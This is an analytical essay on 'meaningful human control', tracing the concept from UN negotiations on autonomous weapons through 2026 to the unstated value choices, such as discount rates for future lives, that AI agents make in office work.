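# Meaningful human control: from autonomous weapons to the value choices of AI agents

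## Autonomous weapons, AI agents and hidden value choices

Meaningful human control means enough human involvement in a machine's actions to serve the legal, moral or safety purpose of that control. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners developed the idea for autonomous weapons and have debated what it means since 2013. AI systems now also do office work, and in doing it they make value choices, such as how much weight to give a future life relative to a present one. Can a standard developed for weapons also govern these choices?

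An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working document of the group of government experts that negotiates on such weapons, contains almost the same definition in draft form. An example is a munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signal matches a stored pattern.

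In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates to those talks, Roff and Moyes (2016) identify two premises behind the demand for control. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clear awareness of the situation, does not exercise substantive control. A civilian official who signs off a ranking without knowing which judgement produced it is in much the same position.

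A general-purpose AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many kinds of multi-step tasks with tools and limited supervision. For example, it may search the web, build a spreadsheet, write a report and send it. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe such a system as acting towards a goal without asking permission at each step. They add that it takes many small actions, each of which may have low stakes, but that their combined effect can still be severe.

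A value choice is a decision that depends on a contestable moral or philosophical judgement, whether or not anyone states that judgement. For example, a city makes a value choice when it decides how much to spend on preventing cars from skidding on wet asphalt, even though it can measure how far they skid.

### Two road-safety schemes

Suppose a city asks its agent to rank two road-safety schemes of equal cost. Scheme A saves 10 lives now. Scheme B saves 14 lives in ten years. The estimates are sound and the agent makes no slip in its arithmetic. To compare the schemes it must decide how many present lives the 14 future ones are worth, and the usual tool in public economics is a discount rate, a percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. At a yearly rate r, the lives that B saves count as

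14 / (1 + r)¹⁰

At 3% this comes to 10.4, and B wins. At 5% it comes to 8.6, and A wins. The schemes tie at a rate of about 3.4%, where (1 + r)¹⁰ equals 1.4. Nobody told the agent which rate to use, and leaving discounting out amounts to choosing a rate of 0%, at which B wins by 14 to 10.

Official rates fall on both sides of the tipping point. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), which British officials use to appraise public spending, sets a standard rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years and a lower rate of 1.5% for effects on health or life. B counts as 9.9 lives at the standard rate and narrowly loses, but it counts as 12.1 at the lower rate and wins comfortably. The guidance assigns lives to the lower rate, so an agent that used the standard rate for a British city would have misread the rules. In a city with no such rule, the same choice would not be a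 misreading.

The two rates differ by one component. HM Treasury builds its 3.5% from 0.5% for impatience (which economists call pure time preference), 1.0% for the risk of catastrophe, and 2.0% for the expectation that people will be richer in future, so that an extra pound will mean less to them. It drops the last component for health, on the ground that an extra year of life does not lose its worth as incomes rise. The guidance gives a plausible range for impatience of 0 to 1%. With the 1.0% for catastrophe added, B never falls below about 11.5 lives in that range. Within the Treasury's range, the ranking therefore depends on whether the agent discounts saved lives as if they were money, rather than on the dispute philosophers know best, over whether later lives count for less merely because they come later.

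Experts still disagree about all of this. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) report "strong and often conflicting opinions" and note that some accounts of welfare set impatience at zero while others do not. They recommend a single rate of 3% for nearly all projects, including health, and would let the money value of health rise over time, by perhaps 2% a year. On those terms, B counts as about 12.7 lives and still wins. They would also end the practice of repeating the calculation with a different discount rate to see whether the answer changes. Under the current guidance, that check applies only to projects that run beyond 50 years, so neither document would prompt the agent to show the city that its ten-year ranking depends on the rate.

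### Stated, open and unnoticed choices

A value choice can enter an agent's work in three ways, which differ in who knew about it.

A value choice is stated if the instructions settle it. For example, a city may instruct an agent to count lives at a discount of 1.5%. The agent then applies that figure, and anyone who disagrees with it can object to the city.

A value choice is open if somebody knows that the task calls for a judgement and leaves that judgement to the agent, as when the city asks for "a fair balance between present and future residents". Developers leave some choices open on purpose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, relies largely on cultivated judgement rather than clear rules and decision procedures. Other choices stay open because the written rules don't settle them. *Stress-Testing Model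 Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced them to rank one value above another. It found contradictions between principles in developers' specifications, and passages that models could interpret in more than one way.

A choice is unnoticed if nobody realises that the task involved a judgement. For example, the official asks for "a ranking by lives saved", the agent uses 3.5% in its formula because such formulas often contain that figure, and the council receives a list with A at the top. Baum and colleagues give a subtler case, in which the leader of a research group has an agent that sorts her mail and declines low-priority meetings. Each refusal has a decent local reason, such as a full slot or an unfamiliar name, and none involves a decision to put journalists before students. Yet over a week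 the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader is committed to mentoring and would reject this pattern if she saw it.

Choices can also change from one kind to another. When an auditor asks the city about the discount rate, an unnoticed choice becomes an open one. It then becomes a stated choice if the council votes for a figure.

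### Evidence that models make such choices

The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic's records of its own users. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from about a week in February 2025 and kept the 44% in which the response depended more on interpretation than on facts. They counted as a value any normative consideration that appeared to influence the response, even if it showed only in the model's recommendations. For example, if a user complains that her job does not suit her, the model may suggest that she reshape the role, which favours personal agency, or use it to build new skills, which favours professional growth. Only 1.4% of the conversations contained no such values. Claude tended to state them when it resisted or redirected a request and left them implicit in routine exchanges.

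The 1.4% figure needs careful interpretation. The most common values were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness, and hardly anyone disputes that an answer should be clear. Claude models also did the labelling, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model whose training stresses helpfulness may tend to find it. The study did not measure the share of conversations with a value choice in the strict sense, one that reasonable people would contest, but that share is presumably much smaller.

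A successor study, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), covered 309,815 conversations with three newer models in 20 languages. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, and still found that Claude leaned towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, may therefore come away with different impressions of its quality. The differences between models were small compared with the variation between conversations. They are relevant here because Anthropic reports that Claude's values vary "in ways we didn't deliberately choose", and they were plausibly unnoticed choices until somebody measured them.

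In a chat, a person reads the answer and then decides what to do, but an agent may act without that step. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, built copies of six shopping, travel, dining and housing websites and gave four agents tasks such as buying milk or booking a flight. In one condition, the agents were told the task but not what the user cared about. They tended to choose cheap options and follow star ratings and bestseller badges. All the milk and headphones they chose came from the cheapest 40% of the range. The researchers conclude that such agents are "not neutral optimizers". This condition yielded only 55 usable runs, on models that are now well out of date. Choosing cheap milk may also just be a sensible guess at what most shoppers want, but it was still the agent that made the guess, not the shopper.

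In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 more recent models on 4,335 tasks, each with a conflict between two values that the instructions never mention. Each task came with two example solutions, one for each value, and a scoring guide for comparing the agent's actions with both. On one inventory of everyday values, privacy ranked in the bottom two for all 14 models. The researchers also gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks. The models' priorities differed sharply between the two formats, so a questionnaire may be a poor guide to what an agent will do at work. Since every task contains a conflict by design, the benchmark does not measure how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

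The city's ranking is a data analysis, and instructions for that kind of work leave many choices open. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents received a dataset, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, then decided how to clean the data, which variables to control for and which statistical method to use. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes agents that worked from the same data and question but with opposing prior beliefs, and reported different, often opposing, conclusions. Many of the agents' decisions in such analyses are technical rather than moral, but like a discount rate, they reach the reader as part of a finished result.

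*Utility Engineering* (2025) also tested discounting directly, by offering models a choice between $1,000 immediately and various sums one to sixty months later. OpenAI's GPT-4o discounted along a hyperbolic curve, which drops steeply at first and then flattens, as human choices tend to do. The test covered only money, over at most five years, so it doesn't establish a discount rate for lives. But it suggests that an agent given no instructions about time may apply a discounting pattern of its own.

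### Four criteria and a test

Roff and Moyes set out their elements of human control for technology in general before they turned to the use of force, which makes it reasonable to try them on a road-safety ranking. They offered them as working tools and did not claim that the list was complete. Slightly regrouped, the elements give four criteria:

- Predictability means that people know in advance, within understood limits, what the machine will do.
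- Understanding means that the user knows what outcome she wants, how the machine works and in what setting it will operate.
- Timely intervention means that a person can act, or stop the machine, while this still makes a difference.
- Accountability means that identifiable people answer for what the machine does, to a known standard.

Each criterion assumes something about the situation in which people apply it, and the test is whether that assumption holds for a value choice. Timely intervention, for instance, assumes that somebody can recognise the moment to step in. With a weapon, that moment may fall between finding a target and striking it. In the city's ranking, it came when the agent put one number into a formula, and the list that reaches the council does not show this. A criterion may fail the test outright, or it may pass only if someone does extra work, such as writing down a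 rate for future lives before the agent starts.

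## How arms-control talks defined human control

The debate over human control was three years old when Roff and Moyes set out their elements in 2016. Article 36, a British non-profit organisation named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons, introduced the debate's central phrase, "meaningful human control over individual attacks", in 2013. In its early papers, the organisation called for adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a deliberate human action to start each attack, and people who are accountable for the result.

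The words "individual attacks" tie the demand to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must verify the target, choose suitable means and call the attack off in certain circumstances. Richard Moyes, managing partner of Article 36, argues in the organisation's background paper for an April 2016 meeting of experts that these duties fall on people, because machines do not apply legal rules. A weapon programmed to strike the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle merely carries out a process, and a commander has to judge beforehand whether that process will be lawful. He concludes that a machine may not go from one attack to the next unless a person makes a legal judgement about each.

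He worried that the word "attack" would gradually come to cover broader operations. A commander can assess the risk to civilians when a weapon searches for a group of vehicles inside a small area she knows. If the vehicles scatter across a region, or the search lasts for days, she knows less about who else is there, yet her army may still call the whole operation one attack. A single approval could then cover many strikes, including some that would be unlawful on their own.

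Office work has no ready-made unit of this kind. When a city tells its agent to rank two road-safety schemes, it approves the whole task, including the agent's choice of discount rate. Usually no rule requires a person to judge that choice separately. Anyone who demands meaningful control over an agent therefore has to settle first which of its decisions a person must judge individually.

### A rival phrase from the Pentagon

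The United States had adopted a different formula a few months before Article 36 published its own. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise considerable judgement over the use of a weapon and still have very little control once it is launched. For example, a commander may study the area and think the strike through, then launch a munition that she cannot recall. "Appropriate" also lets the required level vary with the weapon and the situation, whereas "meaningful" suggests a minimum that applies everywhere.

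The directive may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had published no new version by late September, according to a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*).

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, took up the campaigners' phrase in a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In their account, operators have meaningful control if they make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, if they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the strike is lawful, and if the weapon's design and testing and their own training let them control its use effectively. None of these conditions explicitly requires a way to stop the weapon after launch, so an operator could meet all of them before firing it.

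### The four elements of 2016

Moyes's paper draws on his work with Roff and gives the elements in their original grouping:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the intended result, the machine and the setting in which it will operate
- a human decision to act, made in good time, and the possibility of intervening while it still matters
- accountability to a certain standard

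Technology is reliable if it seldom fails and its designers have made sure that a failure won't cause the outcomes they want to avoid. It is transparent if its users can understand how it works, so transparency belongs under understanding, although it is listed under technology.

The element about timing requires somebody to decide to activate the weapon while the information behind that decision is still current. If the weapon then operates for a long period, Moyes writes that a way for somebody to stop it "may be necessary", which makes intervention the most conditional item on the list.

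Each element adds to the total amount of control, and each has some level that would count as sufficient. Moyes does not set those levels. He asks how large the area around a group of vehicles can get before no commander can make a reasonable legal assessment, and leaves the answer to states.

### From guiding principles to a rolling text

States have discussed human control of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. In 2016 they decided to set up an open-ended group of governmental experts (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The group works by consensus, so a single government can block any wording. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, under which people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The principles refer to "human-machine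 interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, but they do not require meaningful human control. This wording seems to exclude few weapons, if any.

A 2023 mandate went further, asking the group to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts were to write the contents of a possible treaty without any promise that there would be one. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a draft in 2024 and kept revising it as the talks went on.

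The central requirement in the version of 18 December 2025 is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the word "meaningful" does not appear in the text. The phrase shares "judgement" and something close to "appropriate" with the American directive, and "control" with the campaigners' wording. Delegates were still debating what the phrase meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group that follows the talks.

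The GGE on LAWS then lists five measures through which states should ensure this judgement and control:

| Measure | What states should ensure | Criterion it serves |
|---|---|---|
| A | The weapon operates under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics | Accountability, and indirectly understanding |
| B | Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for example through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Predictability |
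| C | The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission | Predictability, with a point at which a person must step in |
| D | People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself | Timely intervention |
| E | The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and engages only military objects | Predictability |

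Three of the five measures mainly serve predictability. No measure is devoted to understanding, but measure A presupposes it, because people can't assess the legality of effects they don't understand. Later provisions address understanding explicitly and cover realistic testing, operator training, and interfaces that people can follow. The same part of the text includes a request that states counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence contradicts it. Measure D is weaker than it looks because of its "and/or". A munition that destroys itself after half an hour would satisfy it even if nobody could call it back before then.

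The text also states some criteria more strongly than others. It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, so predictability is a condition of use. States "must" ensure individual accountability, but the text mostly uses "should" for understanding and timely intervention.

### What the July draft lost

The experts held their final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists two drafts of their report, circulated on 7 July and 3 September, and the adopted version, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

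The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, reviewed the July draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). According to the paper, paragraph 36 of the draft required human judgement and control and set out four measures for achieving them. Paragraph 39(c) required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC urged states to keep both passages and described the requirements on testing and predictability as "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful".

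By then, the July draft had already dropped half of measure E, the part that restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC wanted the restriction restored because other objects may stop being lawful targets before the weapon strikes. A tank or a warship remains a military object, but a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers. The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft lacked.

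According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch told delegates that some governments had complained that paragraph 39 contained words that were not agreed terms of humanitarian law and had no shared interpretation. His September revision kept the paragraph, since many other governments valued it, and added clarifications. What he called a small amendment would require states to ensure only that a weapon "can be understood", because it is difficult to ensure that people do understand it. On a literal reading, a clear manual would be enough even if no operator had read it. Switzerland considered the revision a possible basis for agreement but warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package.

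On the evening of 4 September the chair proposed to "stop the clock", which lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the talks continued into the night. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the final report still dropped the references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and the design and development of weapons. It also narrowed the scope from international law in general to humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on such changes.

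The *Washington Post* published a more dramatic account, which other outlets relayed. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people and on documents it had seen. According to Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text in the final 15 hours. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that they also removed a requirement that humans review the targets an AI system has selected. 谭 adds that this happened in a closed session with the cameras off, and that each country brought about ten lawyers, while smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. The *Post*'s account matches Human Rights Watch's on predictability, reliability and ethics, but Human Rights Watch does not mention the review of targets.

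Austria made its own complaint a week later, at a meeting to prepare the treaty's Review Conference. In the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Austrian delegate regrets "important paragraphs deleted" and fundamental changes that a few delegations introduced at the last minute. He still calls the common ground "no minor feat" and wants negotiations to start from it.

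### What the adopted text still requires

In den Bosch summarised the result at the same meeting. The report characterises the weapons, sets out prohibitions and regulations based on humanitarian law, and includes measures on responsibility and accountability. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Its risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that the weapons' use and expected effects can be understood.

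The wording has changed since December from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". "Human" can describe both nouns in the first phrase but only "judgment" in the second. Turkey also used the new order in its statement on the final evening, so the chair is unlikely to have misspoken. The change may matter little as long as the text still requires human judgement as well as control, but a reluctant government could use it to argue that a technical safeguard, such as a software limit on the search area, counts as control.

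The term "predictability" is gone, but some of the requirement probably remains. Paragraph 32 of the July draft kept the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and Turkey still counted it among the binding formulations on the final evening. Humanitarian law separately forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a commander still has to know roughly what her weapon will do. But states declined to endorse a general requirement that the weapon itself be predictable and traceable. The text also lost its references to design and development, so it covers less of the work of the engineers who could give weapons those properties.

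This matters for AI agents because the developer shapes most of an agent's behaviour long before a user gives it an instruction. An official can limit an agent's task, as a commander limits a search area, but she can't change how its developer trained it to weigh future lives.

### Four readings of one text

Turkey joined the consensus with conditions, which are recorded in the United Nations transcript of the final evening. Its delegate said the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. She also said paragraph 36(d) allows autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. Her reading suggests that 36(d) derives from measure C. Turkey did not want the text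 to become the basis for a binding treaty.

Russia's position at the preparatory meeting was looser still. Its delegate said that human control was important for ensuring compliance with the law, but that states themselves should decide its "specific forms and methods". He saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to bring humanitarian advantages. A state with this view can endorse human control without accepting that it requires any particular measure.

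Other governments wanted to keep control in the text because of its role in assigning legal responsibility. In a United Nations transcript of the debate on paragraph 36, one delegate argues that the concept is needed to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime. If states choose the form of control for themselves, they also have a large say in who is held responsible.

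The ICRC and the campaigners want a treaty that goes beyond existing law. ICRC lawyers argue that a text that only restates humanitarian law would not address the particular risks of these weapons. Human Rights Watch considers the adopted report "significantly watered down" but still a sufficient basis for negotiations, and Austria's assessment is similar. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported such negotiations in September 2026. Automated Decision Research notes that Brazil had spoken for 42 states a year earlier.

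### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts could only make recommendations, and the decision fell to the Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for the subject, had proposed a mandate to negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of two years. A group of seven countries had wanted a draft within one year.

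The conference closed in the early hours of 21 November. States agreed to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the weapons, but they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. According to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of such negotiations, but the United States and others opposed the mandate. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the outcome the lowest common denominator.

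Both descriptions are fair. The experts have a mandate to draft an instrument for the first time; previously they could only formulate elements of one. But they will start from a text that has lost several provisions the campaigners fought for, and The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, remain reluctant about binding rules. The original phrase is now used mainly outside the negotiations. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) was still urging states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

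### Is the phrase too vague to guide anyone?

Critics have made this charge for a decade. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof pointed out in 2016 that the phrase "meaningful human control" attracted wide support partly because it was imprecise, and warned that a loose new standard could weaken the existing rules of humanitarian law. Merel Ekelhof, who studied how armed forces select targets, objected that the debate had become semantic and had lost touch with military practice, in which many people share control over a strike at different stages. The philosopher Scott Robbins has argued that the proposals under that name differ in what they require.

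Article 36 never denied that the phrase "meaningful human control" was open to interpretation. Moyes argued in 2016 that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until somebody specified the control required. The word "meaningful" was there to mark a threshold, and states were supposed to work out where it lies. On this view, the phrase names a topic for states to negotiate, and critics who complain that it contains no answers misunderstand its purpose.

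The record since then supports part of this reply. States with opposed interests did keep talking, and by December 2025 they had provisionally agreed on measures that a commander or an engineer can apply. For example, a third party can check a limit on how long a weapon searches, how far it flies and how many times it strikes. It is harder to say how much vague wording contributed to this. The text no longer included the word "meaningful" by then, and nobody can know whether talks about a more precise phrase would have collapsed or finished sooner.

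Events in September 2026 are harder to reconcile with the idea that states gradually fill in an open phrase, because the words they removed were among the more specific ones. The complaint about the terms in paragraph 39 had been that governments did not share an interpretation of them. "Control and human judgment" survived, although the Turkish and Russian statements show that governments do not share an interpretation of that phrase either. A likely explanation is that "traceable" would commit a government to building something, whereas "control" can describe what it already does. States therefore find it easier to agree on words that each side can interpret in its own way.

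The definition of the weapon is also unclear. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the definition's final wording, which covers weapons and components "operating together" where earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. In a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers, the parts that combine to find and strike a target may change from one engagement to the next. Sari concludes that people may not be able to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. Unless states settle this, they will also find it hard to agree on what a person is supposed to control.

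The measures that did survive also contain vague terms. It is unclear, for example, how well a commander must foresee the effects to anticipate them "adequately". In war, she can look to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, which bind her whatever the new text means. Turkey and Russia could accept a vague formula because they hold that existing law already covers the matter. If this vagueness is tolerable, it is because a developed body of law already applies.

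No such law covers most value choices. The Treasury's guidance sets the discount rate for a British official, but an official in a city without such a rule, told only to keep meaningful control of the agent, cannot tell whether she has done so. Detail like that in measure B would help her more: a list of the choices the agent may make alone, a range for the rate, and the name of the person who makes the decision if a ranking depends on the rate.

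## Why a human should decide, and what control then requires

The city has to know what it wants human control for before it can draw up such a list. A person who is there to catch errors must be able to stop the machine, while one who takes responsibility for the result must know what she is approving. Writers on autonomous weapons have argued for three main purposes: to comply with the law, to have someone to hold responsible, and to respect the dignity of the people a weapon targets.

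### Law, responsibility and dignity

The legal purpose of human control is to catch the mistakes machines make. Testers looking for weak points in image-recognition systems got them to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, infer that even a weapon with a better average record than soldiers could make disastrous errors that a person would have avoided. They want a human "fail-safe actor" to catch such errors. Predictability and timely intervention matter most for this role, because the human has to know where the weapon may fail and intervene before it fails.

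The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might comply with the law better than soldiers do. A machine feels no fear or anger, can follow more cautious rules for opening fire, and may aim more precisely. Arkin asks only that a robot do better than the average soldier. In his contribution to *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, he calls the present situation with civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and argues that scientists should use technology to improve it. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* traces his low opinion of human performance mainly to a US Army survey during the Iraq war. Soldiers admitted to war crimes and described others they had seen, and many did not know what counts as one.

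Arkin also warned of "daunting problems", such as telling targets apart, and did not assume that anyone would solve them. Amoroso and Tamburrini compare weapons with trained and conscientious soldiers, a higher standard than Arkin's, so part of the dispute is about which soldiers the weapons must outperform, and the rest is empirical. If weapons came to outperform both kinds of soldier, the legal case for human control would cover only situations where a person can still correct the machine.

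The second purpose of human control is to have someone to hold responsible. International criminal law punishes individuals, and it generally requires intent or knowledge. If a weapon does something that would be a war crime, the commander may plead that she could not have foreseen it, and the engineers may plead that they could not test the weapon for every battlefield. The result may be a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame. Some lawyers would make the state that deployed the weapon pay for the damage regardless of who was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not accept this as a substitute for criminal responsibility, because compensation repairs a loss but does not declare, as a conviction does, that the act was wrong. Control serves this second purpose only if the person exercising it understood enough at the time for a court to judge her fairly.

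Dignity could require a human decision even if the weapon never made a mistake and a court could always find someone to convict. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people must acknowledge one another as persons even in war, and that this relationship is missing when a machine launches an attack, because nobody decides whether the target should live or die. Peter Asaro, whose 2012 paper on banning such weapons includes the phrase "dehumanization of lethal decision-making" in its title, insists that a human operator decide shortly before each attack. A stop button would not satisfy this demand, because an operator can have the power to intervene without ever deciding that someone should die.

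Critics doubt that a machine can insult anyone. Susanne Burri compares an autonomous weapon to a lion, which shows its prey no disrespect by hunting it. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that she reduces killing to the question of whether the target is legitimate and leaves out the value of the target's life. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concedes that the strongest form of his argument succeeds only if the robot itself does the killing. If a commander kills with the weapon, then a person did decide, and what respect requires of her is largely a matter of convention.

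Other writers object to autonomous weapons because of what machines lack. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, argue that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life, so using one disrespects the people it targets. They ask whether this worry differs from those already raised by long-distance weapons that humans guide. Closer To Truth's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* bases the whole objection on consciousness, holding that a machine may be able to respect life but cannot value it as a conscious being does.

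### Can moral judgement be reduced to rules?

Many of these objections would lose force if the technology improved. In "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for objections that no improvement could remove. John Danaher sets out one of them in numbered steps on his blog, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015):

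1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

Just war theory, the body of thought on when and how people may fight, requires those who fight to be moral agents, so a weapon that cannot exercise moral judgement should not choose targets.

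Purves and his colleagues put most of their effort into premise 2. They cite John McDowell, who argued that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. But the premise does not require a view as radical as Dancy's. John Stuart Mill believed in a general moral principle and still thought rules of conduct must leave room for the person applying them to judge the circumstances.

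They treat premise 1 as close to obvious, because programmers give computers step-by-step instructions. Danaher objects that in machine learning, the programmer tells the system how to learn from sample cases, and the system arrives at its own principles. Developers now build general-purpose agents largely this way.

A defender of the argument could answer that a trained model is still a finite computation, so any judgement it has is codified in billions of numbers. This reply defends premise 1 by taking "codifiable" to mean "computable by some procedure", but McDowell's cases do not establish premise 2 in that sense. McDowell was arguing against a code that somebody could write down and apply mechanically, and nobody can read a model's numbers as moral principles. If "codifiable" instead means "expressible as principles", premise 1 does not hold for systems that learn from examples.

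Purves and his colleagues have other grounds for doubt. They cite Hubert Dreyfus's argument that formal rules could never reproduce the tacit knowledge in human decisions, and they note that few philosophers of mind expect machines to become conscious. They were writing about narrow systems that could not diagnose an illness or hold a convincing conversation, a description that does not fit today's agents.

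But learning from examples also has a weakness. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by relying on snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an agent that has read thousands of economic appraisals may have learned that formulas tend to contain 3.5%, without learning when that rate is appropriate. So even though the rules argument fails, a particular agent may or may not have good judgement.

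### Acting for the right reasons

The same paper contains an argument that grants the machine good behaviour. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever makes life-and-death decisions in war ought to make them for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason involves an attitude, such as believing that some fact counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So a machine that picks the right target still does not act for the right reasons, which counts against deploying it.

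Premise 1 draws on cases of soldiers who trouble us even though they do nothing unlawful. One kills only legitimate targets, but does it out of racial hatred. Another is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral reasons. A policy of recruiting such people in large numbers would be much worse than failing to screen out a few, and Purves and his colleagues think deploying autonomous weapons resembles that policy.

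They conclude that there is a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it, so they stop short of a ban. They accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would face a moral objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They would weigh this objection against the civilians the mine would spare.

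Danaher illustrates the trade-off with a human soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks a wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads the field, and a machine without moral reasons that does so 5% of the time. Critics of the argument see little sense in preferring the soldier. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, points out that real soldiers do not always act as they ideally should, and that a machine incapable of acting for bad reasons may be preferable to them. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also judges the argument unsound. Self-driving cars may also have to choose whom to endanger, yet they attract far less opposition, a difference that Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, regards as unjustified.

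Systems that learn from examples challenge this argument less than the one about rules. A current model can list considerations for and against discounting future lives, and it can change its answer when given a new consideration. If acting for a reason only means being guided by it, the model may meet a good part of the requirement. If it takes genuine belief or conscious awareness, good behaviour cannot show that the model meets the requirement, and the argument already allowed for good behaviour. Premise 3 therefore depends on a dispute in the philosophy of mind that better training will not resolve.

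### From targets to discount rates

Following the paper, Danaher separates three kinds of mistake that a weapon can make. It can get the facts wrong, make the wrong moral judgement, or carry out a sound decision badly, for example too late. In the road-safety case the estimates and arithmetic are correct, so any mistake must be in the moral judgement. Arkin's hopes for machines rest mostly on reducing the other two kinds of mistake.

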